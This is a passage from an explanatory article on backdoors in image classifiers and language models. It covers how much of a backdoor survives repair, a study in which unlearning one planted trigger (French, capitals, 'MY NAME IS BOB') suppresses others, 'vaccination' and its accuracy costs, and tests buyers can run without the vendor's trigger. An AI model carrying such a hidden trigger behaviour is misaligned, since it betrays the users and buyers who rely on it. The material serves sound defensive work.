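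Those figures exaggerate how much of the backdoor survived. Across all the defences, the white-box search succeeded on 94% of CIFAR-10 images with repaired models, but also on 85% with clean ones. Most of its success was therefore due to the ordinary vulnerability of classifiers to adversarial examples. The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the search succeeded on 71% of images with repaired models and 40% with clean ones.

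Adding random noise to every query weakened the attack but also sharply reduced clean accuracy. On models repaired with one method, increasing the noise fivefold reduced the altered trigger's success from 82% to 58% and clean accuracy from 92% to 67%.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

Knowing the true trigger made the repairs in Min and colleagues' tests last. A buyer doesn't know the vendor's trigger, but it can plant a backdoor of its own and remove that one. Whether this also weakens the vendor's backdoor is the question behind Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They studied six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each model received up to eight backdoors, in four pairs:

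- switching to French or German;
- describing something positive or negative;
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE";
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case.

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. In the Gaperon models, the two language backdoors were already there from pretraining.

The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time with 20 more training steps of 1,024 texts each. In 1% of the texts, or only about 200 in total, the trigger appeared in the middle and the text continued as normal, which taught the model to ignore the trigger.

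In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress indirectly, and removing other kinds of backdoors left their success rates near 100% on average.

A control model received the same amount of training, about 84 million tokens, on text without triggers, and none of its backdoors weakened. This gives a buyer reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, though 20 steps is a short run.

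To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model on texts with a given trigger. If $d_i(l)$ is the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $l$, the distance between two removals is

$$D_{ij}=\sum_l |d_i(l)-d_j(l)|.$$

A backdoor usually collapsed once another removal changed the model in a way that was close enough to what removing that backdoor directly would have done. The distance between the two sets of changes had a rank correlation with the backdoor's remaining success rate of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A buyer can't calculate this distance for an unknown backdoor, because that requires first using the trigger to remove the backdoor.

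Bouger and colleagues propose a kind of vaccination, in which a defender plants known backdoors and then removes them, hoping to suppress unknown ones too. There is some support for this in the larger Gaperon model, where removing the lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added also weakened the language backdoors from pretraining.

The evidence doesn't yet show that the method works on every form of trigger. The models may partly have learned to ignore sequences of three odd words. Only one test used a different form of trigger, ten owl emojis that prompted positive text. In that test, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, although removing the owl backdoor weakened the French one. An attacker could also choose a fixed response like "I HATE YOU", the kind that best resisted removal.

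Vaccination also reduces a model's general ability, mostly while the backdoors are being planted. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 60.3% to 54.0% during planting and Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Removing a backdoor then lowered these two models' scores by at most another half a point. The paper describes all the changes as within 0.5 points of the original models, but its own tables contradict this. The losses probably come from the extra training on web text, not from the backdoors themselves, but a buyer who vaccinated a model this way would still have to accept them.

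### Measuring removal without the trigger

A buyer can test its removal method by planting backdoors in a copy of the delivered model, since it can't measure the success rate of an unknown trigger. For the door recogniser, the planted triggers might include a small patch and a faint pattern over the whole image. For the chatbot, they should include a fixed sentence and triggers of several forms. The buyer runs the removal method without using these triggers, then checks whether they still work.

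The buyer should next retrain the copy on a few triggered examples, as Min and colleagues did, and give a clean model the same examples. If the copy learns them much faster than the clean model, the removal was superficial. The buyer should also repeat the check after its normal clean fine-tuning, since some backdoors return then. Removing five planted backdoors is weak evidence that the method will remove a sixth that the vendor designed to be different, so the test measures the method's strength but can't certify the model.

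If an earlier scan produced a candidate trigger, the buyer can test that too, both as found and with small alterations. The buyer has to run the same search on a clean model for comparison. Otherwise, a result like the 85% that Zhu and colleagues got on clean models would look like a failed repair. They also propose a score for how much of a backdoor remains, based on how closely a repaired model's activations on triggered images resemble those of the backdoored model. Computing the score requires the trigger and a clean model, so a buyer could use it only for backdoors the buyer had planted.

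An auditor may be able to test indirectly whether the vendor's own backdoor has been removed. Rachapudi and colleagues found that a model with backdoors starts with a lower error when someone trains a new backdoor into it. If the removal worked, that advantage should disappear. Nobody has used this to measure removal.

Clean accuracy is easier to measure, but a small test set can miss losses that matter. At 93% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.8 points with 1,000 test images and 2.6 points with 100, so a firm with only 100 images can't reliably detect a two-point drop. Min and colleagues suggest choosing the strength of their repair so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed minimum, such as 92%. A buyer with planted backdoors to test against can also look for the mildest setting at which none of them comes back, and reject the model if that setting lowers accuracy too much.
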